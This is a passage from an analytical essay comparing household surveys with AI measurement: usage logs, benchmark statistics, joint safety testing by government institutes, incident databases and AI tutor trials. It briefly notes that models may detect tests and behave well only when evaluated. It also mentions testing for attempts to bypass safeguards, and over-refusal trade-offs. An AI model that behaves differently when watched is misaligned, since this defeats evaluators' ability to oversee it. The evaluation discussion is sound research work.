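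Murugan and colleagues compared each series with features of the countries rather than with the other two series, but their results limit how far the three can disagree. If two series have correlations of *r₁* and *r₂* with a third quantity, the correlation between them must lie within this range:

**r₁ × r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²)]**

National income gives the tightest limits on the correlations between the three measures. Its correlation is about 0.91 with Claude use (on a logarithmic scale), 0.93 with ChatGPT rankings and 0.77 with Microsoft's estimates. If all three covered the same countries, the correlation between Claude use and ChatGPT rankings would be at least 0.71. Microsoft's estimates would have a correlation of at least 0.45 with Claude use and 0.50 with ChatGPT rankings, and the true values could be far higher. These limits are approximate because the sets of countries differ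 (114 for Anthropic, 88 for OpenAI and 106 for Microsoft).

The three series therefore agree that people in richer countries use AI more, but this is a weak test. Misra and colleagues found that access to electricity and the internet also rises with income, so figures on almost any modern technology would probably show the same pattern. Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more.

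Two sets of figures can also be highly correlated even when their levels differ greatly. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared what European workers and firms reported about AI use in 2024 and found a correlation of 0.87 across 31 countries. The correlation would have been the same if every firm figure had been half as large.

### The case for company records

Speed is the strongest argument for company records. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, Microsoft's data showed AI use in China rising from 8% to 20% within months. Eurostat runs its survey once a year and did not ask about generative AI until 2025. Microsoft now publishes quarterly, and IT之家 reports that Microsoft's figure for the United States reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Even if that figure is too low, the increase may still be informative, as long as the method and people's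 habits stay the same.

Company records also cover far more activity than any survey could, and they don't depend on memory. A teenager may not remember how often she used a chatbot last month, but the company has a record of it. The company can also see what she asked, including things she might not tell an interviewer.

Company records contain nothing about people who do not use AI. Parikh and colleagues found that 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used it, compared with 41% of those with a degree. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, 64% said they did not need it, 14% were unsure how to use it and 9% did not know such tools existed. A government would respond differently to each of these groups, but it could not distinguish them using a chatbot company's logs.

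If a million people switch from Claude to Gemini, Anthropic's records will show a fall in AI use even though nobody has stopped using AI. Switching affects Microsoft's method less because it covers many companies' services. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that this method leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs. As more companies add AI to existing products, people may use AI more while visiting the sites Microsoft counts less often.

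Company records also cover only the conversation itself. If a man asks a chatbot about chest pain, the company can count the conversation and classify it as medical, but it usually cannot tell whether he then went to hospital or whether the advice was right for him. An interviewer could at least ask him what he did next.

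## Testing the models: how an AI system differs from a survey respondent

A model evaluation can check whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct, which the company's own records rarely show. Doctors might write the questions and mark the answers in a few days, without involving patients.

Testing an AI model looks a lot like running a survey, with questions, answers and a percentage at the end. The counterpart of the questionnaire is a benchmark, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dataset paired with a method of scoring. Most parts of a household survey have a counterpart in model testing, but none is exact.

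| Household survey | Model evaluation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Task domain, such as all medical questions | A country has a definite number of residents, while a task domain has no agreed boundary |
| Sampling frame | Benchmark | A frame lists the whole population, while a benchmark is already a sample, usually with no list behind it |
| Respondent | System version | A person is one member of the population, while one system version may serve millions of people |
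| Interviewer | Prompt and tools | Interviewers should not affect the answer, while a better prompt can legitimately improve it |
| Non-response | Refusal | Non-response leaves a gap in the data, while a refusal may be the correct answer |
| Translation | Test language | People usually answer in a language they speak well, while a model may be much less capable in some languages |

Treating refusals as non-response would distort the results of a safety test. Suppose testers make 100 dangerous requests, and the system refuses 90 and gives harmful answers to 10. An analyst who dropped the refusals as missing data would report a failure rate of 100% instead of 10%. But a refusal can also be a failure, as when a chatbot won't tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous. Desai and colleagues found that models which score well on refusing dangerous requests tend to score badly on answering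 harmless ones, so a test of only one would favour a system that refuses too much or too little.

### One system and millions of users

A popular chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, whereas a mother's mistake in a MICS survey affects one household's data.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared 267 first-year physics students with three AI models that answered the same questions many times. On eleven of the questions, all three models were right almost every time. On a question about adding velocities, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly always right, but GPT-5.2 was always wrong and usually chose the same option. On another difficult question, the students' mistakes were spread over several options, while the models tended to settle on one. If a class relied on GPT-5.2 for the velocity question, the students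 would agree on the wrong answer, and the teacher would not see the disagreement that normally shows when students are guessing.

The quality of the answers people get therefore depends on which systems they use. If 90% of a country's users have a chatbot that answers medical questions correctly 95% of the time, and the other 10% have one that is right 70% of the time, the average user gets a correct answer 92.5% of the time. The plain average of the two test scores is 82.5%. Testers need surveys or usage records to weight each system's score by its share of users.

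A model may also have seen the questions before. This would hardly matter in a household survey, because a mother who knows that the interviewer will ask about diarrhoea still has the same facts to report. But a model that saw a test question in training may reproduce the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. It cites GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, on which models scored much higher than on new problems of the same kind. Testers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check them.

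Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. People also adjust what they tell interviewers, but when a mother misreports a clinic visit, the visit has already happened and her answer can't change it. In a model evaluation, testers measure behaviour during the test itself, so a model that detects the test could behave well there and badly elsewhere.

Test results also age differently from survey results. If 30% of sick children received rehydration salts in 2025, that will always be true of 2025. A model's test score also remains true of the version tested, but that version may have few users a year later. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) describes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as frontier models "at the time of generation". A product may also get new tools or safeguards without changing its name, which makes it a different system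 version.

The lack of a sampling frame is harder to fix. Nepal's statisticians could draw areas from the 2021 census, but nobody has a list of everything people ask AI systems to do. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17% used random sampling for any of their questions, and another 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, maths exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those exams does not predict how it would handle larger numbers.

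A chatbot company could draw a random sample of questions from its own logs, which would be the nearest thing to a proper sampling frame. But the sample would cover only that company's users, and the questions would come from private conversations.

### Error bars for benchmarks

Many of the statistical methods used in household surveys still apply to testing AI models. Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as five questions about the same medical case. A model that misunderstands the case may get all five wrong, just as neighbours who share a pump all have the same water.

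Take a benchmark of 200 questions in 40 groups of five, with a ρ of 0.3. The formula for the design effect gives 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the 200 questions are only as informative as 91 unrelated ones. If a model gets 70% right, the usual standard error is:

**√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points**

Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.2 raises it to 4.8 points. The 95% margin of error grows from about 6 points either way to more than 9, and another model that scores 76% may be no better.

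*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of correction to Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on fewer than 600 passages, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. That is a design effect of about 9, so the test gives about as much precision as roughly 1,000 unrelated questions would. On a test that puts the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled. This second result matters for international testing because translating a benchmark into more languages increases the number of questions without adding new problems.

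The same model can also give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing test results, points out that a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. Miller separates the two sources of error like this:

**variance of the score = (Q + A / K) / n**

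Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. *Q* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *A* measures how much its answers to a single question vary. Repeating questions reduces only the variance that comes from *A*. In Miller's example *Q* is 1/12 and *A* is 1/6, so asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds. To reduce it further, testers need new questions, just as a survey team needs to visit more households because it would learn little from interviewing the same mother repeatedly.

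Testers have an advantage over survey teams because they can give two models exactly the same questions. Some of the luck in the choice of questions then affects both models equally and drops out of the comparison. If the two models' scores on individual questions are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their average scores is half what it would be if each model got different questions. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third because of an arithmetic error.) MICS interviews different households in each round, so it cannot compare rounds in this way.

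All these formulas assume that the questions are drawn at random from a larger set. MICS meets the equivalent condition because statisticians draw its households at random. For most benchmarks, no such larger set exists, and a margin of error doesn't account for the kinds of question that nobody thought to include. Reporting one would still be an improvement, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare models.

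### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. For Bean and colleagues' review, 29 experts read 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to see how often researchers check construct validity. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

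These percentages are approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the main finding that many AI benchmarks have no definition of what they measure, or a disputed one. MICS requires a clear definition before it accepts an indicator.

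Desai and colleagues checked more directly whether tests of the same thing rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and left out eight benchmarks that had technical problems or did not separate the models well. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label had correlations near zero or below it. A government looking for the least biased chatbot could therefore get conflicting answers from two bias tests.

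Having the same answer and scoring format, such as multiple choice, was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as having the same subject. Survey results also depend on how answers are collected, as the gap between phone and in-person interviews in Nigeria showed.

BBQ, a popular test of bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model.

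Good safety tests can agree weakly if they measure separate problems. For example, a model might be biased against women in hiring without being biased against a religion in news summaries. In that case, "bias" is too broad to be a single indicator, just as MICS has no single indicator called "health".

Some benchmarks also have wrong answers in their marking schemes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored 84%.

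### Easy questions and paid work

Two recent benchmarks try to get closer to what users experience. One, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 86%.

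Small error rates add up quickly. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The 97% figure is enough for somebody who asks one question, but a clinic that wants to automate a daily task needs to know how often the model will be right every time over many tries.

Neither figure shows how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the test concentrates on known weak spots. The results are useful for comparing models and finding faults, but treating them as an overall failure rate would be like estimating children's health nationally from only the villages that have had an outbreak. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which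 should limit contamination.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

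This is much closer to real work than an exam, and a rise that large in 13 months is hard to attribute to the details of the test. But the test still measures capability. The 41.3% is not the share of freelance projects that clients now give to AI, and it doesn't show whether any freelancer has lost income.

### When national institutes test the same model

The closest thing to a MICS protocol for AI models is a series of joint tests by government AI institutes. The institutes belong to a network that was founded in 2024 and now has ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States.

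In the first test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the United States, 94.8% for Britain and 89.9% for Singapore. The teams compared their code and found that they had used different methods to pick out the model's final answer. They had also set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and a shorter limit could cut the model off before it finished. Once the teams had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

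On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the British prompt, 77.5 with the Singaporean one and 82.7 with the American one, which the American team had put extra work into. None of these is the single correct score. The American score probably best shows what the model can do with expert help, which matters when testing for dangerous capabilities. A score from a plain prompt is likely to be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

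The second test, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), was about languages. Institutes from eight countries and the EU tested the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, which avoided the mismatched settings of the first exercise, and Japan and Australia repeated the runs in Japanese and Mandarin as a check. People at each institute then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

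On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in some other languages.

A third AI model also judged every answer, and it disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. If all the Japanese errors had gone in one direction, they could have hidden or created the whole gap between Japanese and English. The AI judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but still gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of another man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The chatbot explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted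 this because of the warning, while the human judge thought the answer encouraged the user.

Vij and colleagues used the human judgements for their main results, but these also have a weakness. Most languages had only a few judges, and different institutes judged different languages. If the French team was stricter than the Korean team, the models would look less safe in French. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in what the models wrote, but differences in strictness could still have had some effect. Researchers could measure this effect by having every team judge the same set of English answers, much as survey researchers use anchoring vignettes.

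Translation caused problems that a household survey would not have. A model answered one Telugu question about a man in Yokohama by drifting into English and naming the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Such nonsense cannot help a criminal, but counting it as safe would make a model look safest in the languages it handles worst. The institutes added a "not applicable" category for unusual cases. Local law also caused problems. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some prompts about misuse no longer made sense.

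The third test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. According to *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, one part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI judges disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In a separate part on hacking, the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The institute recommends making tasks realistic, partly so that models are less likely to recognise a simulation.

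These exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, and they did. But each used different models and tasks, so their results can't show a trend. The results of the second and third were also published without showing which model got which result. A survey has to protect its respondents' identities, but the public has good reason to want to know which chatbot gave the harmful answers.

The network has since started to write down common rules. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, described a "preliminary consensus" in February, and the network published a best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July.

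### Why a model cannot answer for people

A chatbot can answer thousands of questions in an hour, so researchers also use chatbots to simulate survey respondents. They give the model a description, such as a 45-year-old Polish nurse who lives in a small town, and ask it to fill in the questionnaire as she would. This would be far cheaper than sending interviewers to 540 areas of Nepal.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) tested the idea with a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to AI in the 27 EU countries. The researchers gave four models detailed profiles of more than 10,000 real respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The questions formed three scales, covering general views of AI, its effects on working life, and specific uses at work, such as monitoring staff.

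For individuals, the correlation between real and generated answers was between 0.29 and 0.40. Conventional statistical models trained on the real answers reached 0.46 to 0.54. The AI models were much better at putting age and education groups in the right order, although they often exaggerated the differences between them.

For an international programme, the averages for each country are what matter most.

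| Model | General views | Effects on working life | Specific uses at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

These figures are correlations between the real and generated country averages. The highest, 0.73, accounts for only about half of the variation between countries, and 0.19 accounts for less than 4%. All four models also overstated people's hostility to specific uses of AI at work, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Researchers needed the real survey to know which model to trust and how far to correct it.

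D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously optimistic and suggest using synthetic answers for tasks such as developing questionnaires, which seems reasonable. But their test was easier than replacing a survey would be. The profiles came from people interviewers had already found and questioned, so the models did not have to work out who lives in each country. The survey was also two years old, and some of the models may have been trained on its published results.

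Attitudes are also the easiest thing for a model to estimate, because it can infer fairly well what a Polish nurse thinks about AI from what similar people have written. But it has no information about whether a classmate made a fake sexual image of a particular girl in Brazil last month. Any answer it generated would be a guess based on older data, so if such abuse suddenly became more common, the synthetic survey would probably miss the increase.

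### Finding a danger before anyone is harmed

A household survey can count the victims of a harm only after people have been harmed. Testers can examine a model before its release, while the company can still fix or withhold it. It would be unreasonable to wait for survey data on the most serious dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

Governments are already using tests in this way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are also working more with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), which also reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

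Testers looking for dangers do not need a representative sample. If a chatbot gives one tester working instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers, that is enough to show it can, however unusual the question was. Testers are right to concentrate on the worst cases they can think of, even though their results cannot then be used to estimate how the chatbot behaves on average.

A clean result is weaker evidence, because a model that passes 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million similar requests a month could produce up to about 3,000 harmful answers. Users may also try tricks that the testers did not think of.

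## Incident reports, trials and employment records: evidence of harm and cause

Some dangers that testers miss are discovered only when a system harms someone. The AI Incident Database has collected such cases since 2020. Anyone can send in a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The database holds more than a thousand incidents, including a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition.

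The OECD runs a similar monitor, which uses software to search the world's news for incidents and for hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that governments and database operators would describe incidents the same way. The framework does not affect which incidents people hear about.

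The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since 2 August 2025. The duty was due to start a year later for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2026, however, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies will then have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

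These reports should depend less on what interests journalists. But a company has to report a harm only once it has found a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so what gets reported depends a lot on how hard the company looks.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

**incidents recorded = number of users × harm per user × share of harms reported**

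A database shows only the result of this multiplication. Two invented countries show how misleading that can be.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 100 million | 10 million |
| People harmed in a year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of cases reported | 20% | 4% |
| Incidents in the database | 200 | 20 |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 2 |
| People harmed per million users | 10 | 50 |

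An AI user in Country B is five times as likely to come to harm as one in Country A, but the database lists ten times as many incidents for Country A and the same number per user for both. The database misses more of the harm in Country B, perhaps because the country has fewer journalists or because its newspapers publish in a language that the database's editors don't read.

Trends in these counts have the same problem. Suppose Country A's count doubles to 400 the next year, while its users increase to 150 million and growing press interest raises the share of cases reported to 40%. The number of people harmed is still 1,000, and the rate per user has fallen by a third.

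The table is also based on the assumption that each incident has one victim, but an incident can be one person's wrongful arrest or a faulty algorithm that affected thousands of people. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children affected by sexual deepfakes is far larger than the total number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

### What a single report can reveal

Incident reports are much better than surveys at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one teenager in 100,000 each year, a country with five million teenagers will have about 50 victims a year. A survey of 1,000 teenagers would have a 1% chance of including any of them, and a survey of 13,000 would have a 12% chance. But a single family can make the problem public by going to a newspaper or a court.

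Incident reports can also reveal harms that nobody has thought to ask about. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Her lawsuit gave researchers a reason to start asking about this kind of harm, though it could not show how many other teenagers were at risk. Drug regulators collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects for the same purpose, then use other studies to find out whether the drug caused them.

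### Why a survey of users does not show cause

A household survey can supply the denominator that incident databases lack. But it does not show cause, as an invented example makes clear.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers talk to a companion chatbot every day, compared with 10% of the others. 30% of the lonely teenagers and 5% of the others are depressed, and the chatbot has no effect on depression.

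Of the 180 daily users, 34 (19%) are then depressed, compared with 66 (8%) of the 820 other teenagers. Daily users in the survey would be more than twice as likely to be depressed, and a larger sample would measure that difference more precisely without correcting the false impression that chatbots cause it. Analysts could compare lonely users with lonely non-users, but only if the survey had included a question about loneliness. They would also need to know whether the loneliness came before the chatbot use.

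Studies of benefits have the same problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could use. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But keen pupils may have used it more, and they might have done better anyway. Teachers also chose which pupils to give it to.

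A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the tutor at random. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in motivation and other traits, including those nobody measured.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results. All three measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 moves the same student to about the 36th.

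Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers a trial in one district of Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, a tutor that comes with the practice website Khan Academy, in a Tennessee school district. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an assistant that the University of Maryland had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

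| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils in remedial maths in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned at random | 48 classes | 53 year groups | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses |
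| Use of the tutor | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | Typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Test written by an outside firm | School district's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the sessions, setting the goals, putting pupils in pairs with Gemini, and leading a discussion afterwards. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 pupils took the final test. If the researchers had assigned that many pupils individually, the margin of error would have been roughly 0.10. They assigned whole classes instead, and the resulting design effect raised it to 0.23.

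Google and Fab AI also give a larger figure of 0.38 for pupils who used the tutor for at least 12 hours. To calculate it, they assume that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, and credit the whole improvement to the rest. Their estimated gain of 0.016 per hour implies only about 0.19 for 12 hours.

Nearly all the pupils in Tennessee tried the tutor, but they messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. No group in their trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so this comparison relies on a separate, non-randomised study. The small gain may therefore be due to the extra maths practice, and we can't tell how much the AI added.

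The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. The loss of 0.37 standard deviations comes only from sections of the same course. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, points out that few students used the assistant. If the 15% who tried it accounted for the whole loss of 0.29, their grades must have fallen by almost two standard deviations on average. A drop that large would move a typical student to the bottom 3% of the class, yet about 40% of these users opened the assistant for only one session.

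The assistant may have affected students who never opened it, perhaps because instructors taught differently when it was available. But only 15 instructors had it, and a few strict markers among them could have produced much of the difference in grades. The trial is reasonable evidence that putting a chatbot on a course website does not get students to use it, but weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades.

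### Why these results do not rank countries

The trials in the table tested different products, and supervision may have mattered more than the product, so we can't conclude that AI tutors work better in Sierra Leone than in the United States. Teachers in Sierra Leone built their lessons around the tutor. In Maryland, only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer rather than give it.

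The comparison groups differ too. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so pupils without the tutor had less other help there than in Tennessee, where many in the comparison group already used maths software. No protocol could make ordinary teaching the same in both places, nor should it, because a ministry wants to know whether a tutor improves on what its own pupils have now. But researchers can record what the comparison group received, so that readers don't take a large gain over weak schooling as proof of a strong tutor.

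Studies measure outcomes differently, which a protocol could fix. An outside firm wrote the Sierra Leone test without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, whereas a course grade depends on how the instructor marks. Results given in standard deviations are not directly comparable either, because the size of the unit depends on how much scores vary. A gain of five points is 0.25 standard deviations where the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.5 where it is 10, so the same amount of learning looks twice as large in the group whose pupils are closer in ability.

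Two of the products also changed during the trials. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks in Sierra Leone, and Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically from January 2026. Google and Fab AI defend using the latest version on the grounds that schools would do the same. That makes the trial more realistic, but its result then combines the effects of two versions of the system.

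### Three studies of young people's jobs

Researchers cannot randomly assign a generation of workers to live without AI, so they look for its effects in employment records. They usually compare occupations by their "exposure" to AI. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks, even if no employer has tried using it for them.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines hiring on permanent contracts in France. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Statistics Canada also studied hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news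 site Head Topics.

| | Stanford (ADP) | Banque de France | Statistics Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | Young people |
| What it measured | Number employed | New permanent contracts | Hiring |
| Comparison | Same age, less exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Jobs with little exposure |
| Result | 19% gap | Larger fall in exposed occupations | Hiring fell in less exposed jobs too |

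The Stanford figure of 19% is a relative difference, though it is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

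The 19% also should not be compared with the 16% in the study's earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), because the 16%, unlike the 19%, took account of changes at each firm. By the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. UNICEF also publishes the recalculated figure with the new one when a MICS indicator changes.

In France, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. This is a count of hires, which can fall while employment stays the same. If a firm with 1,000 young workers usually hires 200 a year and loses 200, and both numbers drop to 150, it still has 1,000 young workers, but a school leaver looking for a first job is worse off because there are 50 fewer openings. Something like this may be happening, since Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were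 ending too. They also found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The Canadian study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. It compared exposed jobs with less exposed ones. Anyone who had looked only at the exposed jobs would have seen youth hiring fall and might have blamed AI for all of it.

Results can differ even within one country. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the official American household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This may be compatible with the Stanford study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the exposed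 occupations in the payroll data.

### What the job studies would have needed to share

A shared protocol would first have had to define the outcome to measure. Each country could report how many young people were employed, were hired and left their jobs, with permanent and temporary contracts shown separately. It could also publish results for each year of age, so that analysts could build either the American or the French age band.

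The protocol would need a single list of exposed occupations, matched to each country's job titles and fixed before the study begins. If each country made its own list, one might count nurses as exposed and another might not. Countries would also need to use the same comparison group, starting date and adjustment for education. The date and the adjustment matter because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that some of the divergence they measured began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap shrinks once they account for education.

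Coverage would be harder to standardise. ADP's records include only employers that use its software, and the gap is larger in those records than in national surveys. A country with a complete register of workers would not have this problem, so a difference between its results and those for the United States might come from the data.

Even if all of this were fixed, exposure would still be a poor substitute for knowing which firms use AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, had that information for Denmark. They found that industries exposed to AI were losing jobs, but that only about a quarter of the loss was due to firms adopting it. This result supports the Stanford researchers' caution about their own findings, which they call descriptive. They say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

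### Combining surveys with studies of cause

Researchers can roughly estimate a product's national effect by multiplying the share of people who use it, taken from a survey, by its average effect on users, taken from a trial. If 30% of a country's pupils use an AI tutor and a trial finds that it raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all pupils should rise by 0.06 standard deviations. This assumes that ordinary pupils use the tutor as pupils did in the trial, which can be doubtful, as the Tennessee example shows. The survey would therefore have to ask how often pupils use the tutor and whether a teacher is involved.

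There are several ways to connect the two kinds of evidence more closely.

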